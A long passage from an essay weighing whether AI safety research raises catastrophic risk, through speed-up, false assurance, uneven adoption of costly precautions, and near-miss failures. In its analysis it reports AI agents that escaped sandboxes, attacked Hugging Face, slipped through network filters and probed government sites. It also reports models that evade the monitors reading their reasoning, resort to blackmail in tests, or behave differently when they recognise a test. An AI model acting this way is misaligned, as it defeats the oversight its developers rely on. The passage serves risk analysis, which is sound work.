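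Later studies have shown that these correlations can depend heavily on which models are tested and how the benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. When the score also counted the unsafe records that a model caught, the correlation among the 20 was 0.71. Two of the benchmarks seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the conflict disappeared when 18 were tested. R-Judge's main score is also easy to game, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

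*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Safety benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing often rank models quite differently. One test of bias, BBQ-accuracy, agrees better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Whether an area of safety research appears entangled with capability may therefore depend mostly on the choice of benchmark.

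A more direct way to look for speed-up would be to apply a safety method to one model and measure how both its safety and its general abilities change. This would still miss the money, recruits and new competitors that safety work may attract to AI, which may well matter more than a method's effect on test scores.

### Whether safety advocates started the race

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai blames MIRI's plan for drawing DeepMind and OpenAI into the race and for making it hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention. His evidence for the first claim concerns DeepMind. According to an article he cites, Shane Legg came across the idea of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

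If the article is right, this is good evidence that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started, but weaker evidence against safety work. Steven Byrnes points out in reply that Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger in 2000, so that talk can't have been safety advocacy. Byrnes also separates MIRI's attempt to build a Friendly AI from Yudkowsky's efforts to make people take superintelligence seriously. He doubts that the attempt accelerated the race much, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach and its founder Demis Hassabis probably expected MIRI to fail. He thinks the publicity probably did bring AGI closer, but also helped to create the field of alignment. Wei Dai had himself suggested in 2004 that the institute put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI.

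The effects of the plan and the publicity should therefore be measured against different baselines. DeepMind would probably have existed without MIRI's plan. Legg might have found the idea and the money elsewhere without the talk and the introduction, but perhaps a year or two later. Another participant thought it possible but unproven that the plan made it harder to argue for a pause, which would be a separate harm, and asked Wei Dai for examples.

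Funding from people worried about AI may have sped up AI progress more than their research did. A commenter on *what just happened a retrospective of ai alignment* thinks that MIRI's technical work did not make things significantly worse, but reports that some writers say Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of safety research, so if the grant helped OpenAI to grow, it counts as speed-up paid for by people worried about AI. The commenter does not estimate how much OpenAI depended on the grant.

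The evidence is stronger for Amodei at OpenAI. henryaj quotes an account of how he argued for training a much larger language model, which became GPT-3. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. Their resistance suggests that OpenAI would have moved more slowly without him, though other leaders backed him.

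Whether GPT-3's speed-up of AI progress counts against the safety movement depends on why Amodei was working in AI. He says he entered the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medicine, and came to see the risks afterwards. But he had already taken part in a 2013 conversation with MIRI about those risks. It seems fair to attribute some of the speed-up to safety-motivated people, but it is hard to say how much.

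### Anthropic and the call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic to lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company, which is the right baseline. He expected this to happen through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods and practices. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

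Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that he thought a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage.

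His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic has committed to doing this regardless of what others do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he proposed legislation that would also require risk assessments and testing, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

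Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, the weeks lost to GPT-3 and ChatGPT added little risk, except insofar as they led to faster progress later. But he also believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, which means that any speed-up from Anthropic's present position could add a lot. Suppose that an extra year now would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, and that competition from Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward by three months. That competition has then added 1.25 points of risk, and the Race to the Top has to remove more than that for the company to do any net good.

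Amodei's influence could also offset the speed-up. If leading the field gives Anthropic a one in four chance of securing a year's slowdown that would not otherwise happen, the expected delay is three months, which cancels the speed-up in this example. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, which makes a slowdown somewhat more likely. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous and needs regulation, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the company that is winning. That is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the pace, but it doesn't show that slowing down would fail to reduce risk.

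People deciding whether to take a safety job at a leading company face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* says that DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the biggest safety teams and were also the two biggest capabilities companies. People there may see building AI and making it safe as complementary, like building aeroplanes and preventing them from crashing. But many people in the field think the best hope is to delay superintelligence until someone knows how to align it, so they would see helping such a company as the opposite of what is needed.

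Even a small speed-up can cancel the benefit of one safety career. One more such career is estimated to lower the risk by about 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points. If delaying dangerous AI by a year lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, a career does as much good as about nine hours of delay, and a safety researcher who brings dangerous AI forward by more than that does net harm. Nine hours is also what each person would contribute if 10,000 people shared equally in producing ten years of AI progress. On these invented figures, a safety researcher who advances capabilities as much as an average builder cancels their benefit, while one who advances them a tenth as much keeps 90% of it.

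Someone at the company may well have a better than average chance of getting a safety method adopted, which could justify somewhat more speed-up. But a researcher who spends most of their time making agents reliable enough to sell may not differ much from the average builder. Most safety staff probably speed up AI progress by minutes, while a few, like those who developed RLHF or pushed for GPT-3, may have sped it up by days or weeks. The case against these jobs is therefore much stronger for people who could make the company's next product possible than for those who test the finished model, provided the tests can delay its release.

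## Subtracting the effects on who deploys AI, and when

Safety work can raise the risk without making AI more capable, by changing what other people decide to do. A company may release a system sooner because the system looks safe, or lose ground to rivals that skip the precautions it takes. This risk belongs in B along with speed-up, but is harder to estimate because it depends on how executives and governments behave.

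### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Safety research can backfire through false assurance, when solving visible problems gets an unsafe system deployed sooner. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow an AI to be deployed until the problem seems solved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow deployment while it remains unsolved. If leaders delay deployment only for legible problems, solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

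Suppose researchers need ten years to solve the visible problems, and extra work cuts this to eight. One hidden problem, which they have a 5% chance of solving each year, will cause a catastrophe if it is still unsolved at deployment. Their chance of solving it in time is 40.1% with ten years and 33.7% with eight, so the extra work on visible problems adds about 6.5 percentage points of risk.

Wei Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. He also warns that work on a hidden problem can become harmful once leaders recognise that problem, if other problems are still hidden. He applies the same reasoning to MIRI's public advocacy, which concentrates on the danger that a misaligned AI will take over. If somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public might see no further reason to hold AI back.

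Readers asked for examples. Wei Dai's list of visible problems included chatbots that help terrorists build biological weapons or say they want humanity to die out. At first he gave no hidden ones, because he thought most people would dismiss any example as not a real problem, but he later published a list. One sceptic suspected that people neglect many such problems for good reason, and thought most of the philosophical ones could wait until after AGI, provided people could still correct the AGI. If so, the lost time would do much less harm than in the example.

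Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay deployment even if they could see problems. One called the belief that they would "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push leaders to deploy a system even if they had been shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

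Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems would delay deployment. He is right, but the argument may cover much less research than he first suggested. He made it in response to the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. A commenter answered that Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay an AI because of flaws in the document describing how its models should behave. If so, without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

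In the same example, suppose that leaders who don't wait will deploy in year eight whatever happens, and that leaving the visible problems unsolved would then add 10 points of risk. The extra work removes those 10 points if leaders don't wait and adds 6.5 points if they do, so it lowers the risk on average as long as the chance that they wait is below about 61%.

Another commenter distrusted any argument for avoiding a good change because other people will respond badly to it, and gave the standard reply that "good things are good". Wei Dai answered that capabilities research also does harm only if somebody later deploys the result too early or fails to secure it, and people in AI safety don't usually excuse it on those grounds. Dai's answer is fair to anyone who ignores indirect effects altogether. But the prediction can go wrong at each extra decision in the chain, so an indirect harm needs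 more evidence than a direct benefit of the same size. The commenter was more worried about a direct harm, that common ways of solving visible problems make hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

Solving hard problems may also depend on solving easier ones first, as Christiano argued in defence of RLHF. Wei Dai would ask whether an even less visible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on. But a problem that nobody can yet demonstrate is usually harder to make progress on. One commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger is probably just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can test their ideas on realistic systems. By then, leaders will probably be able to see the problem too.

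The two sides may disagree mainly about which problems leaders can see. One commenter cites a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris on how he chooses what to work on. As the commenter understands it, Shlegeris looks for problems that AI companies aren't working on yet but will care about by the time they deploy transformative systems. Many technical researchers would say their problems are of this kind. Early work on such a problem may bring deployment forward, but if the company would otherwise have rushed out a poor solution at the last minute, the work mainly improves the solution.

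### What OpenAI's pauses show about waiting

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some of the best evidence on whether leaders wait. The attack on Hugging Face led to the company's first pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company shut down the service its training runs used to execute code on 20 July, and brought it back with restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and said the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

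By 7 August, OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. It moved work on Astra into more secure systems, and many of the model's workloads stopped until they met the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

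The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more testing in which people or models try to break the system before it could resume. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

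So leaders do sometimes halt for visible problems, and the September pause worked much as Wei Dai's argument predicts. Resuming training required fixing the filters, so a security researcher who fixed them a day sooner might have brought training forward by a day.

But OpenAI didn't wait for every problem its leaders could see. Three days after Astra came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when a tester told them to try, though it also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. OpenAI could check whether it had closed a network gap, but nobody knows how to check whether alignment is solved. Leaders may therefore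 be most willing to wait for problems that look likely to be fixed within weeks.

The pauses were also partial. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59.2%, but the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. Fortune (2026) reports that work on products for customers also continued.

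If each year of delay lowers the risk by 1 point, as in the earlier illustration, the two pauses together lowered it by at most 0.07 points, and even at 5 points a year they lowered it by only about 0.3. Safety work that made the pauses unnecessary would therefore have added little risk through the lost delay alone. It could have added more if OpenAI would otherwise have held back its largest run for many months, or if a long pause would have persuaded other companies to stop.

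Safety research also helped cause the delays. OpenAI restricted Astra because its tests suggested the model was dangerous, and it would have had no reason to do so without the tests and a threshold to compare the results with. Research that measures a danger makes it visible to leaders, as Wei Dai recommends. The objection that safety research gives false assurance applies more strongly to research that makes a known problem appear solved.

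Anthropic's response in August is closer to what he fears. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page report on the risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A pause might have gained little if the safeguards are as good as claimed in the report, but if the report missed something important, safety research helped justify continuing when the company should have stopped.

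Governments may be less willing to halt than companies. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump agreed with China's leader to share information on AI dangers, but said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI expects to pause again, but it has paused only after incidents or alarming test results. Its record therefore gives little reason to think it would pause for years over a problem that has not yet hurt anyone.

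### When only careful developers adopt the measures

Uneven adoption is the backfire in which careful developers take up costly safety measures, careless ones do not, and the careless gain ground. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, argues for it from four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster than labs with less capable AI.
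2. Careful labs develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful labs will adopt more safety standards from outside researchers than reckless labs will.

The argument depends mostly on how its premises combine. Each new standard slows only the careful labs, and under the first premise, that small disadvantage grows into a large one. Eventually the careful labs are so far behind that their precautions no longer matter. The post concludes that when regulation is weak, strong safety research is worse than weak safety research. With weak safety research, careful labs still do some checks of their own, but they stay close enough to the lead that luck or a breakthrough could put them in front.

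OpenAI's experience gives the first premise some support. Before June 2026, its coding agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers did. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. A lab with better agents can probably do more research with the same staff. However, in the previous six months, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed, and agents still did little of the high-level planning. Rivals can also copy the leaders, and the best open-weight models are still only a few months behind, so being ahead has not yet let the leaders pull far away.

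The third premise is close to true by definition, though the size of the difference matters. Suppose again that a careless developer has a 20% chance of building dangerous AI first and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If a careful developer builds it first instead, the chance of a catastrophe is 30%. The overall risk is then 34%, ignoring the pressure that each developer puts on the other. Now suppose safety research lowers the careful developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to 25% and doesn't change the careless one's. The research still lowers the overall risk unless it raises the careless developer's chance of being first from 20% to more than 36%. If the careless developer adopts a little of the research, and its chance of causing a catastrophe falls to 48%, the threshold rises to 39%.

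The author acknowledges that the conclusion could reverse if every lab adopted some safety research, but expects financial pressure to make reckless labs reject even convincing research. This probably depends on the type of research. A careless company would have little reason to refuse a method that made its agents more reliable at no extra cost, but good reason to refuse a test that could delay a release by three months. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for expensive safety measures, so the whole argument depends on how much safety measures cost.

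### What safety measures cost

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step, and the system passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. It monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all other tool use by Astra. OpenAI has not said what share of its total computing the system monitors.

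Monitoring that takes 20% more computing power delays a company by a fixed amount of time, rather than making it 20% slower for good. Suppose the company's computing power triples every year. If it monitors everything, it needs 1.2 times as much computing power to do the same work, which it will have about two months later. If it monitors half of its computing, the delay is about one month. The delay stays the same as long as the percentage does, because the company's computing power grows at the same rate as that of a rival that doesn't monitor.

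Two months could still matter. If we add the two pauses and treat them as complete stops, the delay comes to almost three months, about as long as the best public model's lead over the best open-weight one. The gap could also grow if the first premise is right. If it doubled every year, two months would become sixteen after three years. But if a lab that is behind can copy what its rivals discover, the gap may stay at two months or shrink.

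Computing power is only part of the cost. OpenAI says that making its research systems more secure has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to check each workload before restarting it, and some workloads needed changes. The company has told reporters that it will not charge customers for the monitoring, so the expense adds to its losses. It does not expect to make a profit before 2030. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* also counts the contracts that a careful lab refuses or loses. Its example is Anthropic, which the US government labelled a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department. The label stopped federal contractors from using Anthropic's products.

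Skipping precautions can also delay a developer. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. It then lost two weeks of training and had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure under pressure. We don't know that monitoring would have prevented the attack, but a modest expense beforehand might have been cheaper than the recovery. The post's author acknowledges this but replies that a sufficiently advanced misaligned AI may not reveal itself until it is too late for a setback to help.

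The author also considers whether investors or business customers might prefer safer labs. The author argues that investors who did would be funding safety research and pushing for stronger rules, and few are. Business customers have reason to avoid a lab that leaks their data, but a lab can protect data well and still fail to prevent a takeover. These replies are reasonable, but Anthropic's success counts against the second premise. People have usually seen it as more cautious than OpenAI, and it lost government business, yet by late 2026 it had one of the two strongest public models. A single company is weak evidence, since Anthropic may have succeeded in spite of its caution or may be less cautious than it seems.

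Safety research can also make precautions cheaper. OpenAI uses small detectors so that it doesn't have to run an expensive investigator on everything a model does. If better detectors cut the cost of monitoring from 20% to 5%, the delay in the example would fall from two months to about two weeks, and careless companies would have less reason to refuse to monitor. The argument about uneven adoption is therefore a good reason to prefer research that makes precautions cheaper over research that only adds requirements.

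The post recommends more lobbying and advocacy, if possible without cutting research budgets. In its best scenario, researchers and policymakers develop safety standards together and governments enforce them on every lab. That scenario needs strong safety research, because governments cannot require a test that nobody has invented. Research that puts careful labs at a disadvantage today could later become the basis of a rule for every lab. Its value would then depend on whether the rule takes effect before the careless labs take the lead.

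### The argument from certain failure

Both arguments so far allow that safety research might prevent the catastrophe. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that a serious failure will happen whatever anyone does. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but not stop her from falling. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but one from higher up might kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

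Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. For AI they define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

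For example, suppose a failure would kill 10,000 people at the first level of power, 100,000 at the second and a million at the third. Suppose also that AI is equally likely to fail at the first or second level without safety measures, and at the second or third with them. The measures then raise the expected number of deaths from 55,000 to 550,000.

The paper considers three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to think that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Expecting fewer disasters is not enough, because fewer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, which will then involve a stronger system. In the example, the measures would reduce expected deaths only if they had a better than 90% chance of preventing failure altogether.

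Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, rules or devices, which they call bottlenecking. Safety also needs precision, which destruction does not, so each further improvement is harder than the last. They argue that even if AI helps safety keep pace with the dangers, safety will at some point fall behind by chance, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

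Whether failure is inevitable depends on how the yearly chance of failure changes. If it stays at 10%, there is a 99.5% chance of a failure within 50 years. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is about 19%. The argument about bottlenecks amounts to the claim that the yearly chance cannot fall below some minimum. Even a minimum of 1% gives a 63% chance of failure within a century. The claim may be right, but the paper supports it with analogies. People could also get below the minimum by no longer building stronger systems.

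Mitigation means trying to limit the damage from AI failure, on the assumption that failure will happen. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread. For a final catastrophe, they think mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and some harms, like deaths, cannot be undone. They add that mitigation may make the timing of failure more variable, which raises the average damage if damage grows faster and faster over time. For example, if damage is the square of the year in which a failure happens, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while an equal chance of one in year 2 or year 8 does 34 on average.

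They concede that some measures both prevent and soften a failure. For example, handles fixed to the rock make a climber less likely to fall and give them something to grab if they slip. Many security measures do both. OpenAI has designed its new network controls so that a break-in at one point does not by itself give a model access to the internet or to other internal systems. This makes an escape harder and should also limit how much a model can reach if it does get out.

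Holists argue that we should judge the whole sequence of events, not just the first failure. Some think people will learn from a bad failure and prevent later ones. Others think the benefits of AI outweigh even a risk of final catastrophe, or that if the catastrophe is coming regardless, we should at least prevent smaller disasters before it. The paper illustrates the last view with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but we clearly should save it.

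Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse for the same reason. That reply misses part of the point about learning, because a failure may change what people do next or stop them from climbing again. They admit they have no decisive argument against the view that a severe first failure would end all climbing. Learning can support either side, though. A small early failure may teach people enough to prevent a large one, in which case we lose something by delaying the small one. They grant that the village case is complicated, and add that preventing small disasters may attract money to AI and so bring the final disaster closer.

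The most common complaint is that the paper assumes what it needs to prove. When someone posted the abstract of Cappelen and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, one commenter asked whether it was just assuming the conclusion. Another objected that it overlooked stopping AI development, the main measure Yudkowsky and others argue for. Stopping does not help AI grow more powerful before its first failure, so the third premise is false of it. The paper leaves room for this by suggesting that its argument might support banning some kinds of AI research. As a case against other safety work, the argument should persuade only people who think that failure is almost certain, that an early failure will be survivable, and that nobody will stop AI development in the meantime.

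### Sudden and gradual failures

False assurance and uneven adoption are both more likely to do serious harm if failures come suddenly than gradually. Suppose reassuring research leads a company to release a system too early, which adds 10 points to the chance that a fatal flaw goes unnoticed. If the flaw causes small failures first, and people withdraw or repair the system in four cases out of five, the early release adds only 2 points of risk. If there is no warning, it adds all 10. Gradual failures also slow down careless developers, who have to deal with accidents and perhaps new regulations. If failures come suddenly, these developers face no such setbacks until the catastrophe happens.

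The argument from certain failure is different because it depends on early failures being survivable. Cappelen and colleagues contrast their view, in which the danger grows as AI develops, with Yudkowsky's, in which AGI emerges suddenly and threatens everyone at once. If even the first failure would kill everyone, safety measures that only postponed it could not make it deadlier, and would give people extra years of life. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe should therefore worry more about false assurance and less about delays making failure deadlier.

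Safety work can make failures more sudden if it stops the small ones without removing their cause. Suppose a flaw will cause a catastrophe unless somebody repairs it. The flaw has an 80% chance of causing a small failure first, and people who see one repair the flaw half the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 60%. A safeguard that reduces the chance of a small failure to 20% raises the chance of catastrophe to 90%, unless it also removes the flaw. The safeguard must remove the flaw at least a third of the time to avoid increasing the chance of catastrophe.

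The attack on Hugging Face was a small failure of this kind, since it killed nobody and led OpenAI to monitor much more of its training. If stronger isolation had kept the agents in without reporting their attempts to escape, OpenAI might have trained Astra without noticing that its monitoring was inadequate. A developer can block escapes and still get much the same warning, provided its system reports the attempts and somebody reads the reports and acts on them.

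## Weighing the chance that a safety-motivated attempt fails badly

The calculations so far treat every catastrophe as equally bad. But some critics of safety research think that a failed attempt to build a safe AI could be much worse than a careless project's failure. If they are right, such an attempt could make catastrophe less likely and still do harm overall.

### Karnofsky's objection and "tool" AI

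In 2012 Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had built an AGI it believed to be Friendly. In his scenario, a hundred highly qualified people have checked the institute's formal argument that the AI's goals are safe, and someone switches the AI on. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as the one an unfriendly AI would cause.

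He illustrated his worry with a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a system is secure and later find that it isn't. The proof may contain a mistake, or it may be valid but rest on a bad definition of security, such as one that ignores what an attacker can learn from how long a computer takes to reply. Cryptographers still made such errors after decades of practice. Wei Dai expected that a proof of Friendliness would be harder to get right and that researchers would not have decades to practice.

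Karnofsky thought this understated the danger. The programmers might give the AI exactly the values they had in mind, and those values might turn out to be disastrous. Or the AI might have the right goals but a wrong picture of the world, and nobody might notice the error until the AI had changed a great deal. More generally, he thought complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them, and this plan allowed only one try.

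In the forum thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, Muehlhauser agreed that even the most dedicated team might fail, but replied that not trying was worse because it would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly AI. For any project that joins the race, a 90% chance of failure is a reason against trying only if some alternative is safer.

Karnofsky thought that what he called "tool" AI would be safer than an agent. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, and he thought an AGI could too. It could then help people work out how to make an agent safe, which might make MIRI's earlier theory unnecessary. He argued that MIRI was adding to the risk by encouraging people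 to build agents.

Some objected that a developer would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky answered that a programmer in such a hurry wouldn't slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied that tools have dangers of their own, and that comparing tools with other approaches was part of the institute's job.

Karnofsky's 90% applies less well to today's models because developers release a series of gradually stronger models and correct many of the faults they find, rather than writing down a complete set of human values and then switching on an all-powerful machine. For example, when Anthropic's tests showed models resorting to blackmail, the company changed how it trained later ones. But what developers learn from these faults helps only if stronger systems fail in similar ways, and test results can be misleading if a model recognises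 that it is being tested. Gradual release also doesn't protect against dangers that arise before release, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

Tool AI has done less well commercially than Karnofsky hoped. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that companies have strong incentives to build agents. The same model can often work as either a tool or an agent. A programming assistant is a tool if it suggests a command and waits for approval, and an agent if it runs the command itself. Approving every step takes time, so users have a reason to stop doing it.

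### Why an almost-right AI might be worse

Karnofsky expected a failed Friendly AI to be about as bad as an unfriendly one, but other critics thought it could be worse. An AI whose goals don't involve people would probably displace them by using the resources they need for something else. An AI with almost-right goals would have a reason to keep people, or minds like theirs, in existence, and a mistake in its goals could make their lives terrible.

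A software developer made this argument on LessWrong in 2012, in *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*. Its examples include an AI that loves humanity but decides to put it down like a sick dog, and one that cuts people's brains in two because each half wants slightly different things. The post compares the search for a Friendly AI to looking for mines with a detector that works by hitting the ground.

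The author also doubted that an AI built without any attempt at Friendliness would wipe people out. Humans evolved without being designed to care about other species, yet they protect some of them and sign treaties on whaling. This is weak evidence, since humans have also driven many species to extinction. A commenter argued, without relying on this evidence, that even if an ordinary AI would kill everyone, a nearly Friendly one could be worse, and that programmers always make mistakes. Another replied that people are too unreliable to get that close to Friendliness, so their mistakes would far more likely produce an AI that simply kills everyone.

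Yudkowsky similarly wrote in the thread about Karnofsky's objection that "most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly". He meant that very few of the goals an AI could have would give it a reason to keep people alive and suffering, though he allowed for some exotic exceptions. This is a good reply if a failed attempt leaves the AI with more or less random goals, but it is weaker if the attempt partly succeeds, because its goals are then no longer random. Another participant thought the easiest way to build an evil AI was to try to build a Friendly one and get a sign wrong.

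Brian Tomasik explores that mistake in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. If an AI contained a perfect description of what humans value, but an error turned a plus into a minus, it would work to bring about whatever people value least. The more accurate the description, the worse the result would be. OpenAI once made a sign error of this kind while training its GPT-2 language model, though it produced nothing worse than offensive text. Developers can guard against such errors, for example by having separate teams describe the goals independently.

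Tomasik's second example is somewhat more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, so it creates huge numbers of minds with severe mental illness. Each part of this universe would contain much less suffering than it would after a sign error, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

According to Tomasik, the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no such research, the AI's goals have nothing to do with people, and with perfect research there is no miss. Whether more research helps therefore depends on whether we are past the peak.

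We are probably past the part of the curve where AI has nothing to do with human wishes. Companies already train their models on human writing and judgments because customers want systems that do as they ask. Without safety researchers, companies would still aim at human goals, but with less care. A careless developer who copies half of a published alignment method may even be closer to the peak than a careful one. This is a good reason to expect further research to reduce the risk of a near miss, but it isn't proof, because nobody knows where the peak is.

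### How likely its proponents think it is

Most people who worry about near misses don't think failures usually turn out that way. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses would cause more suffering overall than other failures. An AI indifferent to people might simulate minds in agony if that helped its research, while an almost-right one might avoid causing the worst kinds of pain.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to the risk of extinction in both severity and probability. But that risk includes suffering caused by indifferent AIs, so it isn't an estimate for near misses. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor suggest, for example, that an indifferent AI might create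 vast numbers of robot workers or detailed simulations of Earth's history, some of which might be able to suffer. Each possibility may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens could be considerable.

Gloor discusses near misses more directly in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). He thinks the vast majority of flawed attempts would cause no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI, but that a few could be exceptionally bad. For example, an AI might have values that ignore the suffering of insect-like digital minds. Or a hostile AI might threaten to torture people to get resources from a rival AI that shares human values.

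Gloor, one of the people who have written most about this danger, considers alignment research roughly neutral or slightly positive for people whose main concern is to prevent suffering, even if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures. If researchers take care to avoid those failures, Gloor considers it strongly positive.

### Comparing the chance of success with the chance of a near miss

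Let a good outcome score 1, extinction 0 and a near miss −W. Suppose an attempt to build a safe AI raises the chance of a good outcome by s and the chance of a near miss by m, and that both increases come out of the chance of extinction. The table uses s = 5% and m = 0.5%, and assumes that a good outcome and extinction are equally likely without the attempt:

| Outcome | Score | Chance without the attempt | Chance with the attempt | Change in expected score |
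|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 50% | 55% | +0.05 |
| Extinction | 0 | 50% | 44.5% | 0 |
| Near miss | −W | 0% | 0.5% | −0.005W |

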